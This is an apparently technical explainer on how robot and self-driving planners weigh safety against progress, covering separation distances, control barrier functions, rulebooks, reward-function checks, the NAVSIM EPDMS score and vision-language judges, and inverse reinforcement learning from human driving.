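The person's movement is the largest part, so much of the gain from slowing the robot comes from the shorter stopping time. Many robot cells therefore reduce speed gradually. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the robot stops when a person enters an inner field, runs at full speed when the outer field is clear, and changes speed linearly with the person's distance in between. If the fields ended at 1.2 m and 2.2 m, the robot would run at half speed with a person 1.7 m away.

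Timing assumptions matter as much as they do in RSS. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* stresses that the reaction time must be the worst case. If a neural network that usually takes 0.1 seconds sometimes takes 0.3, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs a safety distance of 1.66 m instead of 1.14 m. The paper leaves out the braking term because its framework aims to avoid stopping the robot at all. This omission is hard to justify for a safety distance, since the term covers cases where slowing down was not enough.

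The opposite complaint is that the rule stops robots needlessly. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) attribute many of these stops to the assumption that the person keeps moving at a constant velocity. They also use the person's acceleration to predict how close the robot and person would get during a worst-case stop. In tests of their two methods on a UR10e arm, the better one mostly adjusted the robot's speed along its path, while the other dodged more. The better method strayed 63% less from the planned trajectory.

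A cell can meet the standard and still make people uneasy, because none of these distances comes from asking workers what feels comfortable. At 0.5 m/s, the example permits a distance of 0.74 m, well inside the 1.2 m that Hall gave as the edge of personal space.

### Constraints with a gradual approach

A plain limit has no effect until the planner reaches it. A *control barrier function* restricts the approach as well. It is a function $B$ that is positive in safe positions and zero at the limit, and the planner must satisfy

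$$B(z_{k+1}) \ge (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)\,B(z_k)$$

where $z_k$ is the state at step $k$, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $\alpha$ is a decay rate. If $\alpha\,\Delta t$ is 0.1 and the robot has a margin of 1 m, it may use up 10 cm in the next step, 9 cm in the one after that, and less each time.

Ravula and Ramesh compared a learned barrier with the soft collision penalty on a simulated seven-joint arm. A plan succeeded if the hand ended within 10 mm of its target and a separate geometric check found no collision at any point in the motion. With one fixed obstacle, the barrier succeeded in 75.6% of attempts, 12 percentage points more than the best of 35 penalty settings. The barrier's decay rate still needed tuning. Values near zero prevented any loss of margin, so the arm stalled, while high values allowed steps large enough to cause collisions. Values between 0.10 and 0.20 worked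 best.

With random obstacles, success fell to 33.0%. Ravula and Ramesh attribute the drop to training the barrier on motions from a planner that ignored obstacles, since the corrected planner visited other positions. A constraint that relies on a learned estimate of safety can fail wherever the estimate is wrong, even if the solver enforces it exactly.

### Rulebooks and strict priority

Hard constraints can also conflict with each other. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page states that a car must veer out of its lane to avoid a sudden obstacle if it can do so without causing another crash. A planner that treated lane lines as a hard constraint could not make that manoeuvre.

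*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used to handle conflicts between rules. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more, and a *rulebook* ranks the rules by priority. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, $x$ does better on some higher-ranked rule. No outcome is infeasible, so when every option is bad, the car takes the least bad one.

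The scores measure how far the car breaks a rule. A speed-limit rule can count the seconds above the limit, and a collision rule can count the energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car still slows down when it can't avoid a crash. Uber's emergency rules in Tempe gave up most of that benefit. For clearance, Censi and colleagues use

$$\kappa(x) = \max(0,\; C_0 - l_x)$$

where $l_x$ is the smallest sideways distance to a stationary vehicle and $C_0$ is the distance the car should keep. In planning tests for a Renault Zoe, ranking clearance above lane keeping made the planned path cross the lane boundary to leave enough room. Reversing the two ranks kept the car in its lane and closer to the vehicle.

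Engineers can read and debate such an order more easily than a list of weights. They can also leave two rules unranked if either choice is acceptable. Censi and colleagues report about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production code. They estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They argue that the public should rank the rules that concern safety and liability through regulation.

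One of their tests shows why those ranks are contentious. Two vehicles appear 12 m in front of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one coming the wrong way in its lane and one in the oncoming lane. The car may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it can't stop in time. With one rule for all collisions, it swerves into the oncoming lane, because the extra distance lets it hit at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that are its own fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. People may well disagree about whether avoiding fault at the expense of a faster impact is safer driving.

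A more general problem with strict priority is that the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. Suppose $C_0$ is 1.5 m and clearance ranks above lane keeping and travel time. If staying in the lane gives 1.49 m of clearance and driving 60 m in the oncoming lane gives 1.50 m, a planner following the rulebook will choose the oncoming lane to gain 1 cm. It would also choose a ten-minute wait for the same gain. Sensor errors are larger than 1 cm, so the planner could accept these losses even when the actual clearance is no greater.

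A lower rule affects the choice between trajectories only when they tie exactly on every higher rule, and measured quantities almost never tie except at zero. The threshold $C_0$ creates ties by giving every trajectory with at least 1.5 m of clearance a score of zero. The clearance rule would hardly work without this threshold, although Abouelazm and colleagues recommend rulebooks as an ordering that needs no thresholds. Collision risk needs a threshold even more, because any movement adds a little risk, and a rulebook that put risk first without a threshold would keep the car from moving.

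The same effect appears when the car can wait, edge past the van, or pass it at full speed. The car waits if risk is ranked first and passes at full speed if delay is ranked first. If the risk rule counts only risk above 6, waiting and edging past both score zero on risk, so the car edges past because that causes less delay.

Treating small differences as ties can leave the planner with no best choice. This can happen, for example, if differences in clearance below 10 cm count as ties and delay decides between tied trajectories.

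| Trajectory | Clearance shortfall | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 cm | 10 s |
| Q | 8 cm | 5 s |
| R | 16 cm | 0 s |

Q is preferred to P on delay, R is preferred to Q on delay, and P is preferred to R on clearance, so the preferences form a cycle. Rounding every clearance shortfall down to a multiple of 10 cm removes the cycle and selects Q. But shortfalls of 9.9 cm and 10.1 cm then round to different values, so a 2 mm difference can again outweigh all lower-priority terms.

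Engineers can also give rules in a rulebook equal rank and combine them into a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues do this with a penalty for changing lanes close to a junction and a penalty for turning, and changing their relative weights changes the planned path. A practical rulebook may therefore use strict priority for a few serious matters and weights within each level, where the limits of weighted sums still apply.

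### Weights that change with the situation

The corridor robot needs a different weight for each trip length to keep the same distance from a person: 5.7 for a 4 m trip, 2.6 for 10 m and 0.66 for 40 m. Engineers can allow for this by making each weight a function of the situation $s$:

$$J(\tau; s) = w_1(s)\,c_1(\tau) + \dots + w_n(s)\,c_n(\tau)$$

A car could give more weight to clearance near a school and more to progress on a motorway slip road, where hesitating is dangerous.

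The simplest way to adapt weights to the situation is to switch between a few fixed sets. Abouelazm and colleagues found several driving rewards that change with features of the scene, and judged that the number of conditions grows too fast for realistic roads. Five terms in eight situations need 40 weights. They suggest *reward machines*, which divide the task into stages, such as approaching a junction and crossing it, with a reward for each stage and explicit rules for moving between stages. Someone still has to write those rules, and a car that mistakes one stage for another will use the wrong reward.

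If the weights depend on where a route goes, a planner can also lower its total cost by choosing a route where the weights are smaller. Suppose a robot's weight on closeness is 3 in open space and falls to 1 in a crowd, so that the robot doesn't freeze there. A route around the crowd has a closeness of 2 and a cost of 6, while a route through it has a closeness of 4 and a cost of 4. The planner picks the route through the crowd because closeness has a lower weight there. Setting the weights from the robot's current situation, and using the same ones for every candidate route, prevents this within a single plan. The robot may then waver at the edge of the crowd as the weights switch back and forth, unless the engineer adds a delay before each switch.

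A planner can also let a person adjust the balance. In the planner that Syed and colleagues built, the user sets a number from 0, for the most cautious behaviour in the training data, to 1, for the most risk-tolerant, and the plan changes without retraining. In one task, a robot arm moves a cube past a gate, lifting it over the top at cautious settings and sliding it through the gap at higher ones. The method assumes that the riskier trajectories in its training data also saved effort. If they were merely careless, raising the number would add risk without saving effort.

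Syed and colleagues give the example of a surgical robot that keeps a wide margin during a delicate step but moves directly in an emergency. The surgeon who sets this trade-off is responsible for the patient, but a robotaxi passenger who changed it to save two minutes would also reduce the clearance for every cyclist on the route.

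## How can an objective be checked against human judgement?

An engineer can test an objective before any vehicle uses it. The simplest way is to pick a few trajectories that people have firm opinions about, compute the objective's total for each, and see whether the totals rank them as people would. Knox and colleagues built on this idea in a list of eight checks for reward functions. The checks work equally well for a planner's cost function.

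| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The objective rewards a way of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre, instead of an outcome |
| Preference order | It ranks a trajectory above one that nearly everyone thinks is better |
| Indifference points | It accepts a gamble that people would refuse |
| Loopholes | A trained program keeps doing something unwanted that the objective rewards |
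| Missing attributes | An outcome people care about has no term |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the objective until one particular program drove well |
| Incomplete description | The designers never wrote down the full problem, including details such as the length of a time step |

An objective that fails any of the top four checks has a fault, while one that fails any of the others needs a closer look. For example, a collision penalty and a repair bill are redundant because both count the dent in the car, but the overlap may do little harm. An engineer can look for a loophole by taking a drive in which the car did something unwanted, editing that behaviour out and scoring both versions with the objective. If the original scores better, the objective encourages the behaviour.

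### Preference order

For a reward-style score $G$, where higher is better, the preference check is

$$G(\tau_A) < G(\tau_B) \iff \text{people prefer } \tau_B \text{ to } \tau_A$$

If the objective is a cost, the trajectory people prefer should score lower. Ranking a single pair in the wrong order reveals a flaw in the objective, but the flaw may be trivial if people barely prefer one trajectory to the other. Knox and colleagues therefore chose a pair on which they expected everyone to agree. In one trajectory, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. An objective ranks the crash higher if the reward for driving well up to that point outweighs the penalty for crashing.

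The check also works on milder cases. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway along the route, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. If the objective measures progress as the share of the route covered, both services average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would certainly choose the one that cancels. So even progress measured along the planned route fails this check.

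### Indifference points

An objective can rank a successful trip above a parked car and a parked car above a crash, yet still accept far too much danger. To find out how much it accepts, Knox and colleagues borrow a method from utility theory. They look for the probability of success $p$ at which a gamble between success and a crash scores exactly the same as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

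Suppose a crash scores −100, staying parked scores 0 and a successful 10 km trip scores +10. Then $0 = 10p - 100(1-p)$, so $p$ is 10/11, or ten successful trips for every crash. The ten trips cover 100 km and the crash comes halfway through an eleventh, which makes 105 km per collision. In general,

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{length of a successful trip}$$

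This objective passes the preference check because it scores the crash below the parked car. But it also scores a parked car below any car that averages more than 105 km between collisions. At that rate, someone who commuted 20 km a day could expect a crash about every five days.

In this example each extra point of penalty adds 1 km, so requiring a million kilometres between collisions would take a penalty of about a million. The indifference point also depends on how the objective rewards success. If the +10 is a flat bonus for arriving, the indifference point for a 2 km trip falls to 21 km, and the objective allows far more crashes per kilometre on short trips than on long ones. If the objective instead awarded one point per kilometre, the indifference point for the 2 km trip would be 101 km.

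The engineer then needs an outside figure to compare with the result. Knox and colleagues used crash rates from police reports. They took the rate for US drivers aged 16 and 17 as a rough guide to what American society accepts, since the law lets them drive. They used the rate for drunk drivers as a guide to what society does not accept.

They also suggest expressing the whole objective in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure it uses to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost. If the objective counted only deaths and the trip's value to the passenger, say $20, it would break even at one death per 580,000 trips. Someone would still have to judge whether that was safe enough, but the rate would be easy to understand.

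### The published rewards of the late 2010s

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers.

Thirteen of the 19 rewarded heuristics for good driving instead of its outcomes. They gave points for staying near the lane centre, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lanes. Each is usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Such hints can help a program learn faster. Knox and colleagues accept them if the designers keep them separate from the real objective and can show that they don't change which behaviour is best. Eight teams in the detailed group used hints, and none had described that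 separation.

Nine reward functions gave enough information for the crash test. Seven of them scored the drive that ended in a crash above staying parked. The other two ranked these correctly, but even under the strictest of the nine, a car would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk 16–17-year-old does. That estimate is rough, because it multiplies the teenagers' crash rate by 37 to account for alcohol, but it could be off by a large factor without changing the conclusion. One of the nine was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by road standards.

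One practical argument for lenient penalties is that a program that is still learning crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is too large, it may learn never to move because that scores best. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a program that already drives passably, or raise the penalty in stages as a temporary aid while the real objective stays fixed. Few designers seem to have considered these options. All eight teams that explained their process adjusted the weights until the program drove acceptably, which suits the weights to one program at one stage of its training.

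These rewards date from 2020 or earlier and came from research, so they aren't evidence of what companies put in their cars. Research practice had not obviously improved by 2024, judging by the many unweighted sums in Abouelazm and colleagues' review.

Newer scoring methods can also produce doubtful orderings. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) scores a trajectory by how well it serves three parties: a policymaker who wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to save time and a cyclist who wants room. In the paper's simulation, a car approaches a cyclist riding ahead at 5 km/h on a road with no oncoming traffic. The car can follow the cyclist or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. With the three parties weighted equally, overtaking with a small gap scored best and following scored worst.

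Most cyclists would presumably rank the medium gap above the small one. The formula for the cyclist's interest helps explain the result. A gap one metre below the cyclist's threshold still earns 82% of the full safety score, while being followed for five seconds longer than the cyclist tolerates cuts the comfort score to 37%. The method also averages over the whole trajectory, so a brief close pass has little effect on the score. Suryana and colleagues found that other weights changed the ranking, and only the judgement of real cyclists, drivers and officials could settle which weights are right.

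### Asking a crowd

Checks like these depend on the engineer knowing how people would judge the trajectories. When the trajectories are less extreme than a crash, someone has to ask people for their judgements. In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues at Motional, a self-driving company, did this on a large scale. They built 92 simulated traffic scenes and 576 drives through those scenes, and made many of the drives deliberately flawed. Sixty-five people recruited online watched pairs of videos of the same car handling the same scene in two ways, and picked the more reasonable driving.

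Each participant had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and had passed a test on easy pairs. Together they made 40,560 choices over 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair. On 763 pairs, more than 90% of the choices agreed, and on 180 the split was 60 to 40 or closer. Helou and colleagues combined the choices into one verdict per pair, and the typical participant agreed with those verdicts 84.1% of the time. An objective that reached that level would match the verdicts about as well as a typical participant does.

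To see which kind of objective comes closest to human judgement, they scored every drive on 14 rules, such as keeping clear of pedestrians, yielding and staying in lane. They then compared several ways of turning the scores into a choice. One was a rulebook, which ranks rules by strict priority. Experts had written it without seeing the crowd's choices. It left 118 of the pairs undecided, so they used a *decision tree*, a short chain of threshold questions about the scores, for those. Another was logistic regression, which here is a weighted sum of cost terms with weights fitted to the crowd's choices. They also compared a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and is harder to interpret.

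| Model | All pairs | Over 90% of people agreed | Split of 60 to 40 or closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 93.3% | 60.9% |
| Weighted sum | 79.1% | 90.4% | 54.3% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 86.8% | 57.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 86.4% | 56.5% |

The overall figures are uncertain by two to four points, so the weighted sum and the rulebook did about equally well, even though the weights had the advantage of being fitted to this crowd. The middle column matters more for checking an objective because it covers pairs with a clear human verdict. The rulebook, with its decision tree, still got about 13% of those pairs wrong.

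In one pair that the rulebook got wrong, the car either passed much too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 people chose the slight straying, but the rulebook ranked the close pass higher because it gives staying on the correct side of the road strict priority over clearance.

Other pairs showed that some thresholds were badly set. All 14 people thought it overcautious to change lanes to stay further from a pedestrian who wasn't on the road. In a pair with a pedestrian on the road, 33 of 34 people preferred the drive that the rules scored as the worse clearance violation, because the car in the other drive was going much faster. Helou and colleagues concluded that the required clearance should increase more steeply with speed. They also found that some rules were missing, including one for giving way at a crosswalk.

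The fitted models made a different kind of mistake. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 people thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable. The random forest and the weighted sum both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. The data included plenty of collisions, which appeared in about 14% of the pairs, but the models were fitted for overall accuracy, and getting one such pair wrong barely lowers it. The rulebook ranks this pair correctly because its top rule forbids hitting pedestrians and cyclists.

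Viewers in the crowd couldn't feel the braking, found speed hard to judge and sometimes couldn't tell whether the car had hit anything, so their agreement with an objective is evidence about clearance and lane use more than about comfort. The scenes were also sunny and had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other traffic didn't respond to the car.

### The NAVSIM benchmark's rule-based score

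Most researchers can't recruit a crowd for every new planner, so they use a formula in its place. The NAVSIM benchmark's current formula is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS. It grades a planned trajectory, typically four seconds long, in open loop. As Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, give it, the formula is

$$\text{EPDMS} = \Big(\prod_{m \in \text{penalties}} s_m\Big) \times \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{averaged}} w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in \text{averaged}} w_m}$$

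Each $s_m$ is a score from 0 to 1 on one rule, and each $w_m$ is a weight. The penalties cover collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and running red lights. As in NAVSIM's earlier score, a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The averaged rules cover time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two kinds of comfort. The earlier score had no rules for driving direction, traffic lights or lane keeping.

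Two of the averaged rules, lane keeping and progress, cause most of the trouble. For lane keeping, the car scores 0 if it stays more than half a metre from the lane's centre for more than two seconds, and 1 otherwise. Progress is the distance the car covers divided by the distance a reference planner would cover, capped at 1. Neither score depends on why the car moved over or slowed down.

Most drivers would go round a stopped van that blocks part of their lane, but a weighted objective can score staying behind it higher. As an illustration, time to collision and progress could each have a weight of 5, and lane keeping and the two comfort rules a weight of 2 each. A car that passes the van, scoring zero on lane keeping and full marks on the other rules, gets 14/16, or 0.875. A car that stays in its lane and covers 70% of the reference distance, with full marks on everything but progress,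 gets 14.5/16, or 0.906. Staying behind scores higher than passing if the car covers more than 60% of that distance.

Song and colleagues first tested the score on the benchmark's recordings of human drivers, reasoning that trained drivers should score almost perfectly. On the benchmark's test scenes, the drivers averaged 0.90. They scored 1.00 for collisions, drivable area, direction and time to collision, but only 0.87 each for lane keeping and progress. To check whether some of the drivers had driven badly, Song and colleagues looked at the low-scoring scenes and found many in which the driver had good reason to move over or slow down.

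They then built a set of trajectory pairs from such scenes, each matching the human driver's trajectory with an alternative from a fixed library. In the lane-against-progress pairs, one trajectory kept to its lane and the other got further. In the progress-only pairs, the human driver made little progress, the alternative got noticeably further, and both scored perfectly on every other rule. The lead author labelled all 1,166 test pairs and discarded those too ambiguous to judge.

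He favoured the human's trajectory in 91.7% of the 663 lane-against-progress pairs, but in only 60.4% of the 503 progress-only pairs. He therefore nearly always agreed with drivers' decisions about when to leave their lane, but often found them too cautious. EPDMS agreed with him on 41.4% of all the pairs, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

That figure is weaker evidence about EPDMS in ordinary traffic than it seems. When two trajectories differ only in progress, EPDMS has to prefer the one that goes further, so in the progress-only pairs it was bound to be wrong whenever the author preferred the slower human trajectory. Song and colleagues chose scenes where they already expected the rules and human drivers to conflict. They also relied on one person's judgement and did not measure whether other people would agree. That could matter a lot, because the people in Helou and colleagues'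 crowd often disagreed with each other.

### A model that chooses the rules

Song and colleagues trained a vision-language model, a program that takes both images and text, to pick the better trajectory in each pair. Its inputs are the camera views, an overhead map of the scene, and the scores for progress and lane keeping. Its choices matched the author's on 76.0% of the test pairs, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 without special training. Always choosing the human's trajectory would have matched on 78.2%, so the benchmark is a weak test of judgement. The model's result still took some skill, because its inputs didn't identify which trajectory was the human's.

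Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, keep the rules and let a model decide which of them apply. Their model looks at the scene and marks each of seven rules as useful or questionable. The system then computes

$$\text{score} = \prod_{m \in \text{penalties}} \big(g_m s_m + 1 - g_m\big) \times \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{averaged}} g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in \text{averaged}} g_m w_m}$$

where $g_m$ is 1 for a rule the model keeps and 0 for one it sets aside. In the van example, setting aside lane keeping raises the car that goes round from 0.875 to 1.00, while the car that stays behind drops slightly, from 0.906 to 0.893. The order now matches what most drivers would do.

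To train and test the system, Sun and colleagues collected 33,577 two-second samples of human driving that had scored poorly on some rules. Annotators judged whether the driving in each sample was reasonable in its context. If they said it was, the rules it had scored poorly on were marked in the training data as irrelevant for that sample.

On 1,083 test samples, EPDMS separated reasonable from unreasonable driving with an AUC of 57.67, while DriveJudge reached 78.90. AUC is the probability, here in percent, that a randomly chosen reasonable drive scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so guessing would give 50.

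That is a large improvement, but the comparison favours DriveJudge in two ways. Like Song and colleagues, Sun and colleagues chose the samples because the rules scored them badly. DriveJudge was also trained on verdicts from the same annotation project, while EPDMS is a fixed formula. The AUC of 57.67 is therefore for hard cases, and EPDMS's AUC could be much higher on a random sample of driving. All the samples also show people driving, and a planner may make mistakes that people rarely make.

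Sun and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on Song and colleagues' pairs, after removing those they considered ambiguous. On the remaining 862, DriveJudge agreed with the label 82.8% of the time, the DriveCritic model 76.3% and EPDMS 56.5%. Sun and colleagues removed 304 pairs, exactly the number of progress-only pairs in which the author had preferred the human's cautious trajectory. Always choosing the human's trajectory matched the label on 608 of the remaining pairs (70.53%), exactly the number of lane-against-progress pairs in which he had preferred the human's trajectory.

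Both matches would follow if the filter had removed every pair in which holding back was the better choice. But Sun and colleagues say they removed pairs by hand when both trajectories were equally good, such as creeping forward and standing still. If the filter did remove every pair that favoured holding back, the filtered test can't show whether a score recognises justified caution, because going further is the right answer in every remaining progress-only pair. The removals would also explain much of EPDMS's rise from 41.4% to 56.5%.

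The choice of score makes little difference to the ranking of whole planners. Sun and colleagues graded eight recent planners with both EPDMS and DriveJudge. DriveJudge gave every planner a higher score, but the two rankings differ only in the order of the third and fourth planners, which DriveJudge separates by 0.001. A researcher comparing these planners' average performance would therefore learn much the same from either score. The choice matters more to an engineer who uses the score to decide whether a particular manoeuvre was a mistake, or to train a planner.

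### What rules still do better

A rule always gives the same answer for the same trajectory and map. Song and colleagues tested whether their model is as consistent by swapping the order in which it saw the two trajectories in each pair. It chose the same trajectory in 81.8% of pairs, so the order changed its choice in nearly one pair in five. An engineer comparing two versions of a planner needs to be able to detect smaller differences than that.

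Rules are also better at measuring. Whether a car was 40 or 60 centimetres from the lane's centre is a matter of geometry, and vision-language models are poor at it. In one pair that Sun and colleagues examined, the DriveCritic model claimed that no vehicle was blocking the road ahead when one was. Their experiments with a smaller version of DriveJudge show how much the rules contribute:

| Method | AUC |
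|---|---|
| Untrained model gives the score directly | 50.06 |
| Untrained model chooses the rules | 56.13 |
| EPDMS, all rules always applied | 57.67 |
| Trained model gives the score directly | 68.67 |
| Trained model chooses the rules | 77.95 |

With the same training, a model that chose which rules to apply scored about nine points higher than one that gave its own opinion. But without training, the model's choice of rules did no better than applying all of them, so the gain also depends on having thousands of human verdicts to learn from.

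Selecting among existing rules can't compensate for a missing one, because a trajectory that gets full marks on all seven rules keeps its score whichever of them are selected. DriveJudge would miss a car's failure to give way at a crosswalk unless it also led to another measured fault, such as a short time to collision. Helou and colleagues discovered that they lacked a crosswalk rule by examining the pairs where their rules and human judgements differed, and an engineer could examine DriveJudge's errors in the same way.

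The most important advantage of rules is that they can guarantee a penalty. In EPDMS, a car that is at fault for hitting a person or another vehicle always scores zero, and hitting a static object halves its score. In DriveJudge's formula, the model can set aside the collision rule like any other, and the collision then doesn't lower the score. The model's instructions say that this rule should always count, but the training data contradict them whenever annotators approved a drive that the collision rule had scored low. Some of those low scores may come from errors in the recorded positions of other vehicles, and setting the rule aside is reasonable in those cases. An engineer can restore the guarantee by fixing $g_m$ at 1 for collisions and letting the model adjust only the rules for lane keeping, progress and comfort. The system would then wrongly fail some good drives because of bad position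 data. That is a modest drawback in a benchmark, and a smaller risk than failing to penalise a real collision, especially since Sun and colleagues propose using DriveJudge as a reward for training planners.

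## What can human demonstrations teach a planner?

Comparing an objective with people's verdicts can show that its weights are wrong, but it doesn't supply better ones. Recorded driving is one possible source of better weights. A driver who waits behind a cyclist for two seconds and then overtakes with plenty of room has traded delay against clearance, and a planner's weights set the same trade-off. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses such recordings to infer an objective that would explain the driving.

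### From a recording to a set of weights

The method describes each trajectory by its *features*, which are cost terms without their weights, such as seconds of delay or missing clearance. It also needs alternative trajectories that the driver could have taken at that moment but didn't. It then looks for weights that give the driver's trajectory a low total cost compared with the alternatives.

Real drivers don't minimise anything exactly, so the most common version treats their choices as partly random. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced it in 2008 as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The probability of a trajectory falls exponentially with its cost:

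$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{-J(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad J(\tau) = \sum_i w_i c_i(\tau), \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{-J(\tau')}$$

Each extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the model matches the average features of the demonstrations and is otherwise as random as possible, which is why it is called "maximum entropy".

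The best weights make the demonstrated trajectory $\tau^*$ as probable as possible. Its log-probability is

$$\log P(\tau^*) = -\sum_i w_i c_i(\tau^*) - \log Z$$

Differentiating the first part with respect to $w_i$ gives $-c_i(\tau^*)$. The second part gives

$$-\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial w_i} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\tau} c_i(\tau)\,e^{-J(\tau)} = \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,c_i(\tau)$$

which is the average value of the feature under the current weights, written $\mathbb{E}[c_i]$. The full gradient is therefore

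$$\frac{\partial \log P(\tau^*)}{\partial w_i} = \mathbb{E}[c_i] - c_i(\tau^*)$$

The weight on delay goes up if the model's expected delay is higher than the delay the driver accepted, and down if it is lower. With rewards instead of costs, the sign flips, and the gradient is the demonstrated features minus the expected ones.

For example, suppose a driver behind a cyclist has three options and chooses to overtake with 1.4 m of clearance. The features are delay, in seconds, and the shortfall in clearance below 1.5 m, in units of 10 cm. The starting weights are 1 for delay and 0.2 for shortfall.

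| Trajectory | Delay | Shortfall | Cost before | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 6% | 15% |
| Overtake at 1.4 m (the driver's choice) | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 38% | 56% |
| Overtake at 1.1 m | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 56% | 29% |

The expected delay is $0.06 \times 4 + 0.38 \times 2 + 0.56 \times 1$, or about 1.56 seconds, and the expected shortfall is about 2.62 decimetres. The driver's trajectory had a delay of 2 seconds and a shortfall of 1 decimetre, so the gradient is −0.44 for delay and +1.62 for shortfall. A step of 0.2 times the gradient changes the weights to 0.91 for delay and 0.52 for shortfall. The driver's trajectory now has the lowest cost, and its probability has risen from 38% to 56%.

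With only this one demonstration, further updates would keep increasing the weights, because the averages match exactly only if the driver's choice has a probability of 100%. If drivers made different choices, the weights would settle at finite values. For example, if seven of ten drivers overtook at 1.4 m, two at 1.1 m and one stayed behind, the weights would be 1.42 for delay and 0.89 for shortfall.

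*Maximum-margin planning* does not use probabilities. It requires the demonstrated trajectory to cost less than every alternative by a margin, which is usually larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. With the starting weights above and a margin of 1, staying behind already costs at least 1 more than the demonstration, so only the close pass affects the update. The maximum-entropy update uses all three trajectories, weighted by their probabilities.

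Learning from data seems to matter more than which of the two methods is used. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) compared both methods with weights that an expert had tuned by hand, keeping the prediction model the same. Both learned objectives produced more human-like behaviour than the hand-tuned one, and maximum entropy did marginally better than maximum margin. The comparison is biased towards learning, though, because the learned weights were fitted to human driving and then judged partly on how closely the resulting behaviour resembled it.

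### Many objectives explain the same choice

The driver's choice in the example is consistent with a wide range of weights, because overtaking at 1.4 m is optimal whenever a decimetre of shortfall is weighted the same as a third of a second to two seconds of delay. Suppose the same driver later has to choose between staying behind and saving four seconds by passing at 1 m. An objective that equates a decimetre with half a second would favour overtaking, and one that equates it with a second and a half would favour staying behind, although both fit the recording perfectly.

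*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because several rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. For example, an objective that scores every trajectory equally makes all behaviour optimal. The maximum-entropy model rules out this objective because it would give the driver's choice a probability of only one in three. The model can also select a single ratio of weights from a mixed record like that of the ten drivers above, but it does so by assuming that all ten share one objective and differ only by chance.

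If demonstrators really have different preferences, the fitted weights may describe none of them. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, therefore learned a distribution of cost functions instead of a single one. The distribution captured the variety of behaviour better on synthetic and real driving data, and the driving styles extracted from it matched how participants in a user study interpreted them. A planner still has to pick one objective from that distribution for each ride.

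The choice of features also limits which preferences the weights can represent. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) fitted a cost function to filmed motorway traffic, with and without a term for courtesy to other drivers. The version with the courtesy term reproduced the recorded driving better. Without that term, a fit would have to attribute slowing to let someone merge to some other preference, such as a preference for low speed. A planner using those weights might then drive slowly on an empty road.

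Averages can hide where a behaviour happened. Suppose a driver waits behind a cyclist on a blind bend and overtakes another on a straight road. A planner that overtakes on the bend and waits on the straight could have the same average delay and clearance. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving*, raised this objection to matching average features. Using recordings from Beijing motorways, they chose weights that minimise the expected distance between the planner's trajectory and the human's in the same situation:

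$$\min_w \sum_i \sum_j P(\tau_{ij})\, d(\tau_{ij}, \tau_i^*)$$

Here $\tau_{ij}$ is candidate $j$ in situation $i$, $\tau_i^*$ is the human's trajectory and $d$ is the distance between them. This penalises a planner that overtakes in the wrong place, but it brings back the parked-van problem, which affects any training loss based only on distance from the human's trajectory.

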